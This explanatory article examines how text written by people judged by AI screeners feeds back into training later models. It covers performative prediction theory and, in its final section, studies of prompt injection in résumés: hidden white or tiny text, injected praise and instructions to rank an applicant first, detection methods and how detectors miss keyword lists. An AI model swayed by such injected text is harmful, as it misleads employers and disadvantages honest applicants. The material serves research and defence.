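# When the people an AI system judges write the data that trains its successor

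## How does text by the people being judged come to train the judge?

AI systems judge a lot of ordinary people's writing. Employers use them to rank résumés, shops to filter product reviews, social media platforms to find posts that break the rules, and search engines to order web pages. People often write differently when they know or suspect that a machine will judge their text. Some of the text that firms use to train new AI systems has already been judged by an earlier system, so the people being judged write part of the next judge's training data.

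A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. *Training* means running the program on examples and adjusting the parameters until its outputs fit them. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with a *label*, the right answer as far as the firm knows. For a résumé screener, the input might be a résumé and a job description, and the label might be whether the applicant got an interview. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories or scores how likely they are to belong to one.

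### One résumé, four steps

The Californian company Eightfold makes a product that screens job applicants. According to a company notice about New York City's law on automated hiring tools (Eightfold, 2025), its model compares a candidate's résumé or application with the job description and produces a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Recruiters can view candidates in order of score, though they remain free to hire anyone. A hypothetical applicant for a data analyst's job might score 2.5.

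The loop begins when *a model's decisions create an incentive*. Our applicant does not have to guess what the model rewards. According to Eightfold's *Responsible AI*, candidates on its personalised career sites can see how well they match a role, which of their skills align and where the gaps are before they submit. This makes the process more transparent, and it also shows candidates what to change.

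Second, *people change what they write*. She replaces "produced monthly sales reports" with "built SQL reporting pipelines" (SQL is a language for querying databases), and the score rises to 4. This is *strategic adaptation*, which means changing what one writes or does to get a better decision from a model.

Third, *the changed text enters a training set*. The employer invites her to an interview, and the vendor stores that outcome beside what its software extracted from her résumé. Eightfold's *AI-powered talent matching* describes training a model on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate with a job, all with known outcomes. The model learns from features, which are measured properties of the input, such as the overlap between the candidate's skills and the job's. The software recorded these features when each pairing arose, so her record reflects the rewritten résumé she submitted.

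Fourth, *the next model behaves differently*. Its training data includes one more case in which "SQL" is paired with success. One case among tens of millions has almost no effect, but ten thousand applicants who took the same hint might have some. Eightfold's descriptions document the first and third steps for a working product, but include no measurements of how applicants rewrote their résumés or how the rewriting affected a later model.

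The label deserves as much suspicion as the text. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a paper by Eightfold staff, counted a candidate as successful on evidence such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. These outcomes show what the employer did, not how well the candidate did the job. Many organisations would rather predict job performance, but DataRobot's *Score Incoming Job Applicants* warns customers that the number of people hired into a role limits the data. The old screener helps decide who those people are. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the same gap in lending, where later data can contain only the loans that the bank approved based on an earlier model's predictions.

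Recruiters' decisions may also depend on the score. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 people chose candidates with help from a simulated AI system, which in some conditions made recommendations by race alone. When it favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants picked majority-white sets 90.4% of the time. When it favoured non-white candidates, they picked majority-non-white sets 90.7% of the time. Without any AI, the split was close to even. Working recruiters may defer less than the participants did, but if they sometimes follow the score, the stored outcome partly copies the old model's output. It is then close to *model-labelled data*, which is training examples labelled by an earlier model rather than by people or outcomes. A résumé that misled the old screener then enters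 the new training set with a good label.

### Two routes into training

Our applicant's résumé became training data by the *direct route*, in which a firm retrains its own classifier on its own files. Search engines use a version of this route. Slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) presented in its antitrust case against Google list documents, queries, click logs and rating data as the training data for a ranking model called RankEmbedBERT. Search Engine Roundtable, covering a court document from September 2025, reports that the model was trained on 70 days of search logs plus scores from human quality raters. The clicks and ratings serve as labels, and website owners write their pages partly to win those clicks.

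The *indirect route* is longer and involves more parties. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect public text. An AI company uses it for *pretraining*, a language model's first training on a very large body of text. Pretraining needs no separate labels because the model learns to predict the next piece of text, which is already in the data. *Fine-tuning* follows, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Someone else then gives the finished model a résumé to grade. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that recruiters already use general language models this way, both for one-off decisions and inside large pipelines.

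Anzenberg and colleagues tested how well general language models judge job candidates. They gave nine language models a résumé, stripped of personal details, and a job description, and asked for a relevance score, with no extra training. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The best general model reached 0.77 and Eightfold's own model reached 0.85. Eightfold is a vendor testing its own product, and newer models have since replaced the ones it was compared with. There may also be a feedback loop. If recruiters saw Eightfold's scores when they made the decisions used as labels, some of its model's lead comes from agreeing with decisions that its scores had influenced.

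Some résumés do end up in crawled training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. The auditors took a random 0.1% of the collection and searched the text inside the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter". Of the 3,634 matching images that could still be downloaded, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The auditors tied 168 of those to a real person's online presence, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents in the whole collection. They treat this estimate as a lower bound.

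That is good evidence that job seekers' documents enter training sets without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence about the loop. CommonPool holds images with captions, whereas a language model learns mostly from plain text. CommonPool also draws on web crawls from 2014 to 2022, so most of these résumés were probably written before applicants began using chatbots to write them and writing them for chatbots to read.

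LinkedIn falls between the two routes because it trains on its own members' text, but for general writing tools. JD Supra's *LinkedIn’s New Generative-AI Policy* lists the data covered by the company's November 2025 terms: profile details, public posts and comments, and job-related data such as résumés and answers to screening questions. PPC Land reports that LinkedIn uses résumés saved to members' accounts but excludes information tied to specific job applications. The training set would then contain the adapted text without the employer's decision on it. After the Irish regulator intervened, LinkedIn also reduced the kinds of personal data it would use and the time period it would draw from, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*.

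A single product can combine both routes. Eightfold converts each résumé into a list of numbers with a pretrained language model, then feeds those numbers into a scoring model that it trains on hiring outcomes. Résumé-like text on the public web could in principle affect the language model, and applicants' own files affect the scoring model.

### What firms disclose

Most of what the public knows about training data in hiring comes from vendors, and Eightfold discloses the most. Its engineer writes that few matching systems "continuously retrain based on recruiter behavior, hiring outcomes, and evolving workforce signals", which implies that Eightfold's does, though he gives no schedule. In another article in its *Responsible AI* series, Eightfold acknowledges that it has to keep revising its training data because the language of résumés changes over time.

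The courts are now considering whether a vendor may reuse data from one employer's applicants to build a tool for all the others. Two job seekers sued Eightfold in January 2026, and in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* they allege that the company keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people for unrelated jobs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the tool runs on data that candidates share intentionally or that customers provide, that the company does not scrape social media, and that the claims have no merit. His answer addresses where the data comes from but not whether the company reuses it.

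Other vendors differ widely in the data they use. Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore* says that HiredScore, another screening product, which Workday owns, uses "learning sets" with a balanced share of positive and negative examples of candidates whom employers considered. It rules out social media and web data, but does not specify which customers' candidates are included or how often Workday retrains. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, says in *Our Commitment to Innovation and Ethical AI* that it trains no models on the personal data it holds for employers and instead uses anonymised or aggregated figures, such as the number of applicants and the time to hire.

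Litigation brings out only some of the facts. In the discrimination case against Workday, the court held that attorney-client privilege covered certain bias-testing data and declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, Corporate Compliance Insights reports. Google had to disclose more. It had kept its interaction data, logs and rater scores confidential until September 2025, when a judge ordered it to share training data with qualified competitors, though not with the public, according to PPC Land.

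On social media, the known examples of training on users' data involve general-purpose systems. *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data* (Brice, 2024) reported that LinkedIn had begun training on members' posts by default, to help users write and to recommend content, and that Meta was also harvesting its users' data. A moderation team could create a direct loop by retraining the filter that removes posts, using users' posts and the staff's verdicts on them. A review site could do the same with suspected fakes, but a policy on generative AI isn't evidence that either does.

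### Influence now and influence later

Much of the research on manipulated text covers only its effect on the decision being made. Two such papers study *prompt injection*, text meant to steer a model that reads it at decision time, without any training. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that short passages inserted into synthetic résumés can shift their ranking. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tests language models as hiring judges in six formats, from yes-or-no decisions to ranked lists, and finds that successful attacks can also make the model's decision inconsistent with its own assessment of the candidate's qualifications and its stated reasons.

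Processing a résumé doesn't change a language model's parameters, so the next applicant faces the same model. Training on the résumé changes the parameters very slightly, and that change applies to everyone the new model judges. In Greenhouse's *Candidate Insights*, for example, OpenAI's model processes candidates' data to answer recruiters' questions. OpenAI may keep the inputs for up to 30 days, but Greenhouse promises that no customer data trains external models. If that promise holds, an instruction injected into a candidate's data could sway an answer but would not affect a later model.

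How well a passage sways the model's decision is therefore a poor guide to its effect in training. A passage in a prompt is a large part of what the model has to go on, but in a training set it is one item among millions, has to get past the filters, and has no effect until the next training run.

The two effects can be opposite. Suppose an inserted sentence moves an applicant to the top of the list, where a recruiter notices it and rejects her. The stored example then pairs that kind of sentence with failure. If the recruiter had missed it and offered her an interview, the same sentence would have been stored with a success label.

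### Four kinds of author

People who write for a model want different things, and the differences matter for what their text does to a training set.

- Some improve *in substance*. Our applicant takes a course, learns SQL and adds it to her résumé.
- Some improve only the *presentation*. She has used SQL for years and now says so in the words the screener rewards.
- Some *deceive*. She has never used SQL and lists it anyway, or hides an instruction to the model in her file.
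- Some want to *change the model itself*. They place text where a firm will train on it, alone or in an organised group, and may not care what happens to their own application. Security researchers call the hostile version *data poisoning*.

An invented example shows why the first three need separating. Suppose 100 applicants list SQL and 80 of them can use it. If another 100 who cannot use it add the word, the share of people listing SQL who can use it falls from 80% to 40%. If the newcomers could always use SQL but had never thought to mention it, the share rises to 90%, so rewriting a résumé to suit a machine can make it more informative. If the newcomers have just learned SQL on a course, the share also rises to 90%, and 100 more people can do the work. Anyone training the next model sees the same word in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they need a label that reflects real ability,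 or some *provenance*, meaning a record of who wrote the text, where, when and under what incentive.

The deceivers' case is an example of *Goodhart's law*, an idea from economics. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home, which raises the count without improving what it used to indicate about the household.

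A model can also change its own future data without anyone gaming it. If a navigation app sends enough drivers down the fastest road, the road fills up and stops being the fastest. Wilson and Caliskan point to a study that linked the rise of ChatGPT to changes in the words people use in conversation, and they expect later models trained on such language to adopt the changes even more strongly. The theory of *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives, covers both these cases and deliberate adaptation.

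## What does theory predict when a model is retrained on data it has provoked?

The oldest part of the theory, *strategic classification*, covers how people respond to a single model that a firm publishes once and does not retrain. These people know the classifier's rule and can change their features at a cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players called Jury and Contestant.

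### A game between a jury and a contestant

Jury is the firm or school that makes the decisions, and Contestant stands for everyone it judges. Each person has features x and a correct answer h(x), which is +1 if Jury ought to accept them and −1 if it ought not to. The game has two moves:

1. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 or −1 for any set of features.
2. Contestant sees f and may change x to x′, at a cost c(x, x′).

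Contestant's payoff is f(x′) − c(x, x′). Going from −1 to +1 raises f by 2, so a person whom f would reject changes their features only if they can reach some acceptable x′ at a cost below 2, and they choose the one with the lowest cost. People whom f already accepts change nothing. Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f(x′) equals h(x), so its decision on the altered features has to match the right answer for the original ones.

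Hardt and colleagues also use the book-buying example mentioned earlier, with a school as Jury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one family for each number of books from 1 to 200, and that children from homes with more than 100 books do well. A book costs 0.04. Families will buy 49 books to get in, for 1.96, but not 50, which cost exactly 2. If the school accepts everyone with at least 101 books, every family that started with 52 or more gets in. If it requires 150, only families that started with at least 101 get in, and every decision is right. Jury does well by anticipating the response, but some qualified families now have to buy up to 49 books that nobody will read, and Jury's payoff doesn't include that expense.

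Book prices make the problem easy because the cost is a value for the state a family reaches minus a value for the state it starts from. For such *separable* costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P equals NP. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows that a family of classifiers ordinarily learnable from examples may stop being learnable once people respond strategically, even when the costs are very simple. It remains learnable if the problem has some extra geometric structure.

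Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made assumptions about how much a spammer would lose by making each possible change. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is a large loss because it defeats the purpose of the spam. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the simulated spammers gamed only a little and the assumed losses were very inaccurate.

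Two assumptions limit how well the game describes the loop. First, the correct answer h(x) stays fixed whatever people do, so the game treats every change as presentation or deception and cannot represent an applicant who takes a course and really learns SQL. Second, Jury learns from labelled examples that nobody has yet altered. A firm that retrains on last year's applications has no such examples, because last year's applicants were already writing for last year's model.

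### When the model shifts its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) focuses on retraining. Its main tool is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises once a firm deploys the model with parameters θ. Strategic classification is the special case in which deployment changes the features but not the labels.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on an example z. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a fixed distribution. Here the firm should care about the *performative risk*:

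PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) concludes that a firm therefore has two ways to lower its risk. It can *learn*, which means fitting the data that people currently produce, or *steer*, which means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

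Two kinds of model then deserve a name:

- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. It does best on the data that it itself provokes.
- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data it provokes, when that data is held fixed. Retraining on this data would return the same model.

A firm can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data, retraining, and seeing whether the model changes. Confirming that the model is optimal is much harder, because data collected under one model do not show how people would have responded to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since nothing in the incoming data contradicts them, even though a better model may exist.

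Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining rule *repeated risk minimisation*. The next model, θ(t+1), is the one with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t)), the data that the current model provoked.

### A worked example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can be recast as a hiring example. Let X be +1 for applicants whose résumés mention SQL and −1 for the rest. The model predicts a chance of success of 1/2 + θX. The true chance is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the feedback. The feedback arises because a high score brings some extra attention, which helps the applicant succeed.

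In this example, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and the loss is squared error. When the next model is fitted to the data from the current one, its best θ is the gap that people actually show, so retraining follows θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t). The table starts from a model that gives everyone 50%.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance with SQL | True chance once deployed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
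| First retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Second retraining | 0.22 | 72% | 72.2% | 0.2007 |
| Third retraining | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.22% | 0.2006 |
| Stable model, μ/(1 − ε) | 0.2222… | 72.22% | 72.22% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal model, μ/(1 − 2ε) | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

Each retraining removes nine tenths of the remaining distance to the stable model, whose predictions come true exactly. The optimal model overstates the advantage of SQL applicants by 2.5 percentage points. This makes the outcomes slightly more lopsided and so easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds to it. "Optimal" here means that the model minimizes the firm's loss, even though it lowers the chances of applicants without SQL.

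The gap between the stable and optimal models widens as feedback grows. With μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, the stable θ is about 0.083 and the optimal θ is 0.25, three times as large.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, wherever it starts.

The loss must be *γ-strongly convex* in the parameters θ, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a bowl with curvature γ. Any given dataset then has one best model, and the loss keeps rising as the parameters move away from it. The loss must also be *β-jointly smooth*. Training follows the slope of the loss, and smoothness means that changing an example or the parameters by some amount changes that slope by at most β times as much, so a small edit to a résumé can't change the training sharply.

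The last condition concerns how people respond to the model. The distribution map must be *ε-sensitive*, which means that when the parameters move by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance. The movement of the data is measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting how much data has to move and how far. Retraining converges if ε is below γ/β.

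In outline, the proof has three steps. Suppose two models differ by a distance d. By sensitivity, the data they provoke differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes that training follows then differ by at most βεd. By strong convexity, the retrained models differ by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, every retraining brings the two models closer together, and after k rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)^k times its starting value. With a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings are guaranteed to cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value, while the same guarantee takes nearly 690 retrainings with a ratio of 0.99.

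Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss is a straight line in θ rather than a bowl, and retraining moves θ back and forth between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly people react.

A second theorem bounds the distance between a stable model and an optimal one. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L_z times any change in an example, that distance is at most 2L_zε/γ. The stable model is therefore nearly optimal when people react weakly to it and the loss is sharply curved. Otherwise, it may be a poor substitute for the optimal model, and a firm cannot rely on gradient descent to find the optimum instead, because the performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss is strongly convex.

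The example of the school and the books shows how retraining can stop at the wrong cut-off. Suppose the school starts with a cut-off of 101 books and retrains each year on how its pupils did. Families with 52 to 100 books have all bought up to 101, so almost everyone at exactly 101 is unqualified, and the best cut-off on that year's data is 102. The next year families bunch at 102, and the cut-off rises again. After 24 retrainings it reaches 125, where 25 of the bunched families are qualified and 25 are not. Raising the cut-off would now create as many errors as it removed, so the school stays at 125 and keeps accepting 25 unqualified families. A cut-off of 150 would make no errors, but the school can't tell that from the data it collects at 125.

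### A simulated bank

Perdomo and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a credit-scoring simulation. They used a public dataset of 18,357 borrowers, with ten features for each. About 45% of the borrowers had defaulted. Borrowers could change three of these features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held. The bank used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and a penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex.

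Each round, every borrower shifted the three features to lower the predicted risk of default, with a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The best response was to move each feature by ε times its weight in the model. The shifts did not change whether the borrower defaulted. The bank then retrained on the shifted data.

The model settled within a few rounds for small ε but never settled for large ε. Only one setting, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. Perdomo and colleagues also ran a method that takes a single training step per round. It converged for small ε even though none of the settings met its stricter condition. So, at least for this population, retraining can converge even when it doesn't meet the theorems' conditions.

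The simulation runs the third and fourth steps of the loop in full but uses a formula for the second. The formula is also mild, because it moves every borrower by the same amount in the same direction, so no borrower overtakes another in the bank's ranking. Real applicants differ in what they know, what they can afford and what they are willing to fake.

### When retraining never settles

The simplest example of failure in Perdomo and colleagues' paper is a model with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1, which is also its prediction. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and always 1 otherwise. If the first model has θ = 0, every outcome is 1, so the next model predicts 1. Every outcome is then 0, so the model after that predicts 0, and retraining alternates between the two forever.

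A phrase on résumés might behave this way. While screeners trust it, everyone copies it, and it predicts nothing good about an applicant. Once screeners stop trusting it, only people who mean it write it, and it becomes informative again. In the mathematical version, every retrained model is as wrong as it can be, with a squared error of 1. A model that stayed at 1/2 and never retrained would have a squared error of 0.25, the lowest possible.

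The jump at 1/2 causes the trouble. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if outcomes respond to forecasts without jumps, at least one forecast will come true when published. Decisions with a cut-off create jumps, as when a doctor treats patients whose risk exceeds some level or a recruiter calls only applicants who score 4 or more. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that such cut-offs make D(θ) discontinuous, and they call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

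Their solution is to let the firm choose at random among several models. In the alternating example, suppose it deploys θ = 0.5 half the time and θ = 0.499 the other half. The pooled outcomes are half zeros and half ones. The best single model for that pool is θ = 0.5, with an error of 0.25, while the mixture's error is about 0.2505. Retraining on the pool would barely reduce the error, so the mixture is nearly stable even though no single model is.

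An earlier paper by the same pair, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), proved that such mixtures always exist and that common methods of continual learning find them, however the population responds. Those methods may need a very large number of deployments. If the loss is convex, the newer algorithm needs roughly d·log(1/e) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and e is the error the firm will tolerate. A model with 20 parameters and an error of 0.01 would need about 90, before constant factors. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform may deploy only a few dozen new models a year, so even a small model would take years. A language model with billions of parameters would need billions of deployments, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

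A firm that insists on a single model faces a harder problem. Plain retraining works when the ratio εβ/γ is below 1, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete just above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm, even with a squared loss and a population that responds linearly. They also prove that for any method that learns only by retraining and looking at the result, the number of retrainings needed can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

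These worst-case results show that for some populations no efficient method works, but not how common those populations are. For ordinary strategic classification, where changing one's features has a fixed cost, nobody yet knows how hard it is to find a stable model, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding an optimal model is NP-hard, and the new paper proves that even a local optimum, which no single change of label would improve, is hard to find.

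### Strong feedback with something real underneath

Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot influence, such as the quality of a video, and partly on the model's prediction, because a platform shows people what it expects them to watch. In the simplest version, the average outcome equals quality plus b times the prediction.

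If a video has quality 1 and the feedback b is 2, the model's influence is twice as strong as the signal. Plain retraining from a prediction of 0 then gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. A penalty on large predictions can prevent this. Engineers call it *regularisation* and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. With a penalty weight of 4, each new prediction is (1 + 2 × the old one)/5, so the sequence runs 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and approaches 1/3. The prediction for a video with quality 2 would approach 2/3, so the scores shrink but the ranking is right.

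In this model, the firm can work out the strength of the feedback, b, from two retrainings, whether or not the process has converged. The second step (0.08) is 0.4 times the first (0.2), and multiplying 0.4 by 5 gives b = 2.

The ranking holds only if feedback affects everything equally. Hardt also gives formulas for the case where the effect varies. Suppose two videos both have quality 1, but one has b = 2 and the other gets no boost from the platform's attention. With the same penalty, the first ends up at 1/3 and the second at 1/5, despite their equal quality. For résumés, the gap would favour the phrases that benefit most when a recruiter sees a high score.

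Hardt's result is also in tension with a warning from Anagnostides and colleagues that more regularisation can eliminate the equilibria worth finding. In Hardt's simplest model, the firm can use a formula to recover the original stable point from the penalised one, but it has no such formula for an arbitrary population.

### Learning from people who have already reacted

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm sees the whole population. In practice, it might test a screener with a few employers, retrain it on how their applicants respond, and then sell it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on such a sample works for the rest of the population.

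Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the error that rise with the share of people in the sample who react to the predictions. The limits can also rise with each retraining, exponentially if the reactions are strong enough. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. An employment office that sends more people on training courses helps more of them, but this also makes its data less informative about people it has not yet met.

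In the worst case, the sample and the population respond to predictions in opposite ways. Drivers in a trial of a navigation app might trust its forecasts and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere distrust them and make them fail. Retraining on the trial data would then make the model look increasingly accurate even as its forecasts for the wider population got worse.

Their advice follows from the bounds, which give the first model, trained before anyone reacted, the strongest guarantee for people outside the sample. The later data are still useful because they show how many people react, which helps estimate how the model will affect the population. But the guarantees cover the worst case, so a retrained model may well have lower error in practice when conditions are more favorable.

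The bounds are loose, as an example using German employment records shows. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or 3%, changed at least one recorded feature within 14 days. From this the formula limits the gap between the model's training error and its true error to about 0.3 in logistic loss. For comparison, always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.69. Sampling noise accounts for 0.01 of the limit and people's reactions for the other 0.29. The records contain no predictions from a deployed model, so the 1,816 changes stand in for reactions to one.

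### How far the theory reaches

The convergence theorem does not cover language models, because they are neural networks and their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) partly fills this gap by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, since they rarely know its parameters. It shows that retraining converges to a stable model, or close to one, if the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is, and the data respond smoothly enough to those predictions.

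The drawback is a stricter measure of how far the data have moved, which requires every model to provoke the same kinds of examples, though in different proportions. With text, people break that condition whenever they invent something, such as a euphemism or a hidden instruction that no earlier résumé contained.

The test case in that paper comes from content moderation, where a platform rejects a post and the user rewrites it. In the simulation, which again used credit data, a rejected person swaps their changeable features for those of someone chosen at random. The network had two layers, with six hidden units. It converged where the theory predicted it would, and Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the stable network relied less on the features people could change. But the guarantee for such networks holds only if everyone faces at least a 67% chance of rejection, whatever the model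 predicts about them. The model can only move that chance between 67% and 100%, so its influence is small by design.

Language models raise further difficulties. On the indirect route described earlier, applicants write for one company's screener and another company's crawler collects the text, so D depends on several firms' models at once. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions of the theory in which many learners shape the same population, but these also require limits on how strongly people respond. Other results cover generative models that train on their own output. Hardt works out when the result of repeated training on a mixture of real and generated text stops depending on the starting model. These results don't cover text that people write to get a favorable judgment from a model.

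The sensitivity ε is the most important number in the theory and the one researchers have measured least. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a distribution map from the real world. In experiments, researchers either invent the data or, as with the simulated bank, apply an invented response to real data. Building a real map would mean deploying many models on real people and recording what each one provoked, which is slow, costly and sometimes unethical. A field experiment in Kenya, described in a later section, is a rare case in which researchers watched real people respond to a published rule. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats estimating the sensitivity from data as a key step towards valid margins of error, both for public policy and for language models that learn from their own deployment.

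The basic theory also assumes that people finish reacting before the firm retrains. Drivers may do so within hours, but loan applicants can take years to work out what a bank rewards, and the bank may wait years more to see who defaults. Some versions of the theory account for gradual adaptation by letting the data depend on past data as well as on the current model.

Even perfect convergence would be little evidence of a model's merit. Suppose recruiters always follow the screener's score, so that the stored outcome repeats the prediction, which is the extreme case of model-labelled data. Any screener, even one that ranks applicants by surname length, is then performatively stable, because retraining on its own predictions returns the same model. It is also performatively optimal, because its measured loss is zero.

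## How do job applicants adapt to AI screening, and what would a new screener learn from them?

Unlike the applicants in the theory, real applicants mostly have to guess what a screener rewards. Some of their guesses leave traces in their files, and the easiest traces to count are words that software can read but people can't see.

### Text hidden from human readers

An applicant can hide text in a résumé by making it white on a white page or shrinking it to a speck. A recruiter who opens the PDF sees nothing unusual, but the software that extracts the text picks up every word. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 real résumés held by hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Of these, 83,277 came from the company's candidate-matching product and date from July 2024 to November 2025.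 The other 113,405 came from several applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers store applications, and go back to July 2019.

Zhang and colleagues' main detector works in two stages. Simple rules first flag text that is smaller than 4 points, is too close in colour to its background or leaves almost no ink on the page. A language model then reads only the flagged passages and decides whether each is an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a watermark left by a file converter. A second detector gives a model the page images and the extracted text and asks it which text is missing from the images. This detector costs 134 times as much per résumé, so they used only the first on the full collections.

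They checked both detectors on 62,029 résumés and read samples by hand. All 100 sampled cases that both detectors flagged were real, as were 60 of 100 that only the first flagged and 41 of the 85 that only the second flagged. Overall, about one in seven of the first detector's flags is false.

That detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the recent collection and 0.91% of the longer one. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate of about 1% a lower bound, since the detector must miss some cases. But false alarms inflate the estimate, and the search for misses covered only 100 résumés that both detectors had cleared. It found none, but up to about 3% of cleared résumés could still be missed cases, which would be more than the detectors found. The 1% is therefore a less reliable measure of what applicants do than of what the detector catches.

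In the longer collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. In the recent collection, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The estimated number of such résumés in hireEZ's matching product kept growing because total applications grew faster than the rate fell. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they have no data on applicants' motives.

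Applicants who hide text in their résumés mostly hide lists of skills, and some hide work experience or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. They were already doing this in 2019, when the target was an ordinary keyword search. Fewer than 10% of the résumés with hidden text contain an instruction to the model. Hidden skills may also work better than instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before they score it. The name of a programming tool fits under skills, but a command like "Hire me" has no matching field.

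Keyword lists also get past general-purpose prompt-injection detectors, which look for commands. In a test set of 10,000 résumés with 100 known cases, two such detectors found 7 and 5 of them. A third found 87 but flagged nearly every résumé.

The hireEZ data show what people write, which is the second step of the loop, but include no hiring outcomes. Experiments in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* give some idea of when injected text helps an applicant. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, ranked ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés contained an extra sentence that either praised the applicant as exceptionally well qualified or instructed the model to rate the applicant above everyone else.

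When all ten applicants had the same experience and only one added the praise, DeepSeek moved that applicant up by 4.2 places on average. The largest possible average rise was 4.5 places, from position 5.5 to first. The praise had less effect on GPT-4o-mini, raising the applicant by 0.6 places, while the order made a difference of 2.4 places.

The gains shrank as more applicants added the sentence, and with DeepSeek they were close to zero once about 80% did. This is partly arithmetic, since if eight of ten applicants add the sentence and take the top eight places, their average gain is only one place, and if all ten add it, the average gain has to be zero. The sentence may still affect the model as much as before. The two applicants who added nothing would drop from the middle of the list to the bottom, so people may feel they have to add the sentence just to keep their place.

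Differences in quality offered some protection against the praise. In a pool where five applicants had ten years of experience and five had five, DeepSeek raised the rank of a less experienced applicant who added the praise in 41% of rounds, compared with 86% when all applicants were equal. The order still lifted a less experienced applicant in 93% of rounds, by 6.5 places on average, which is enough to pass most of the more experienced group.

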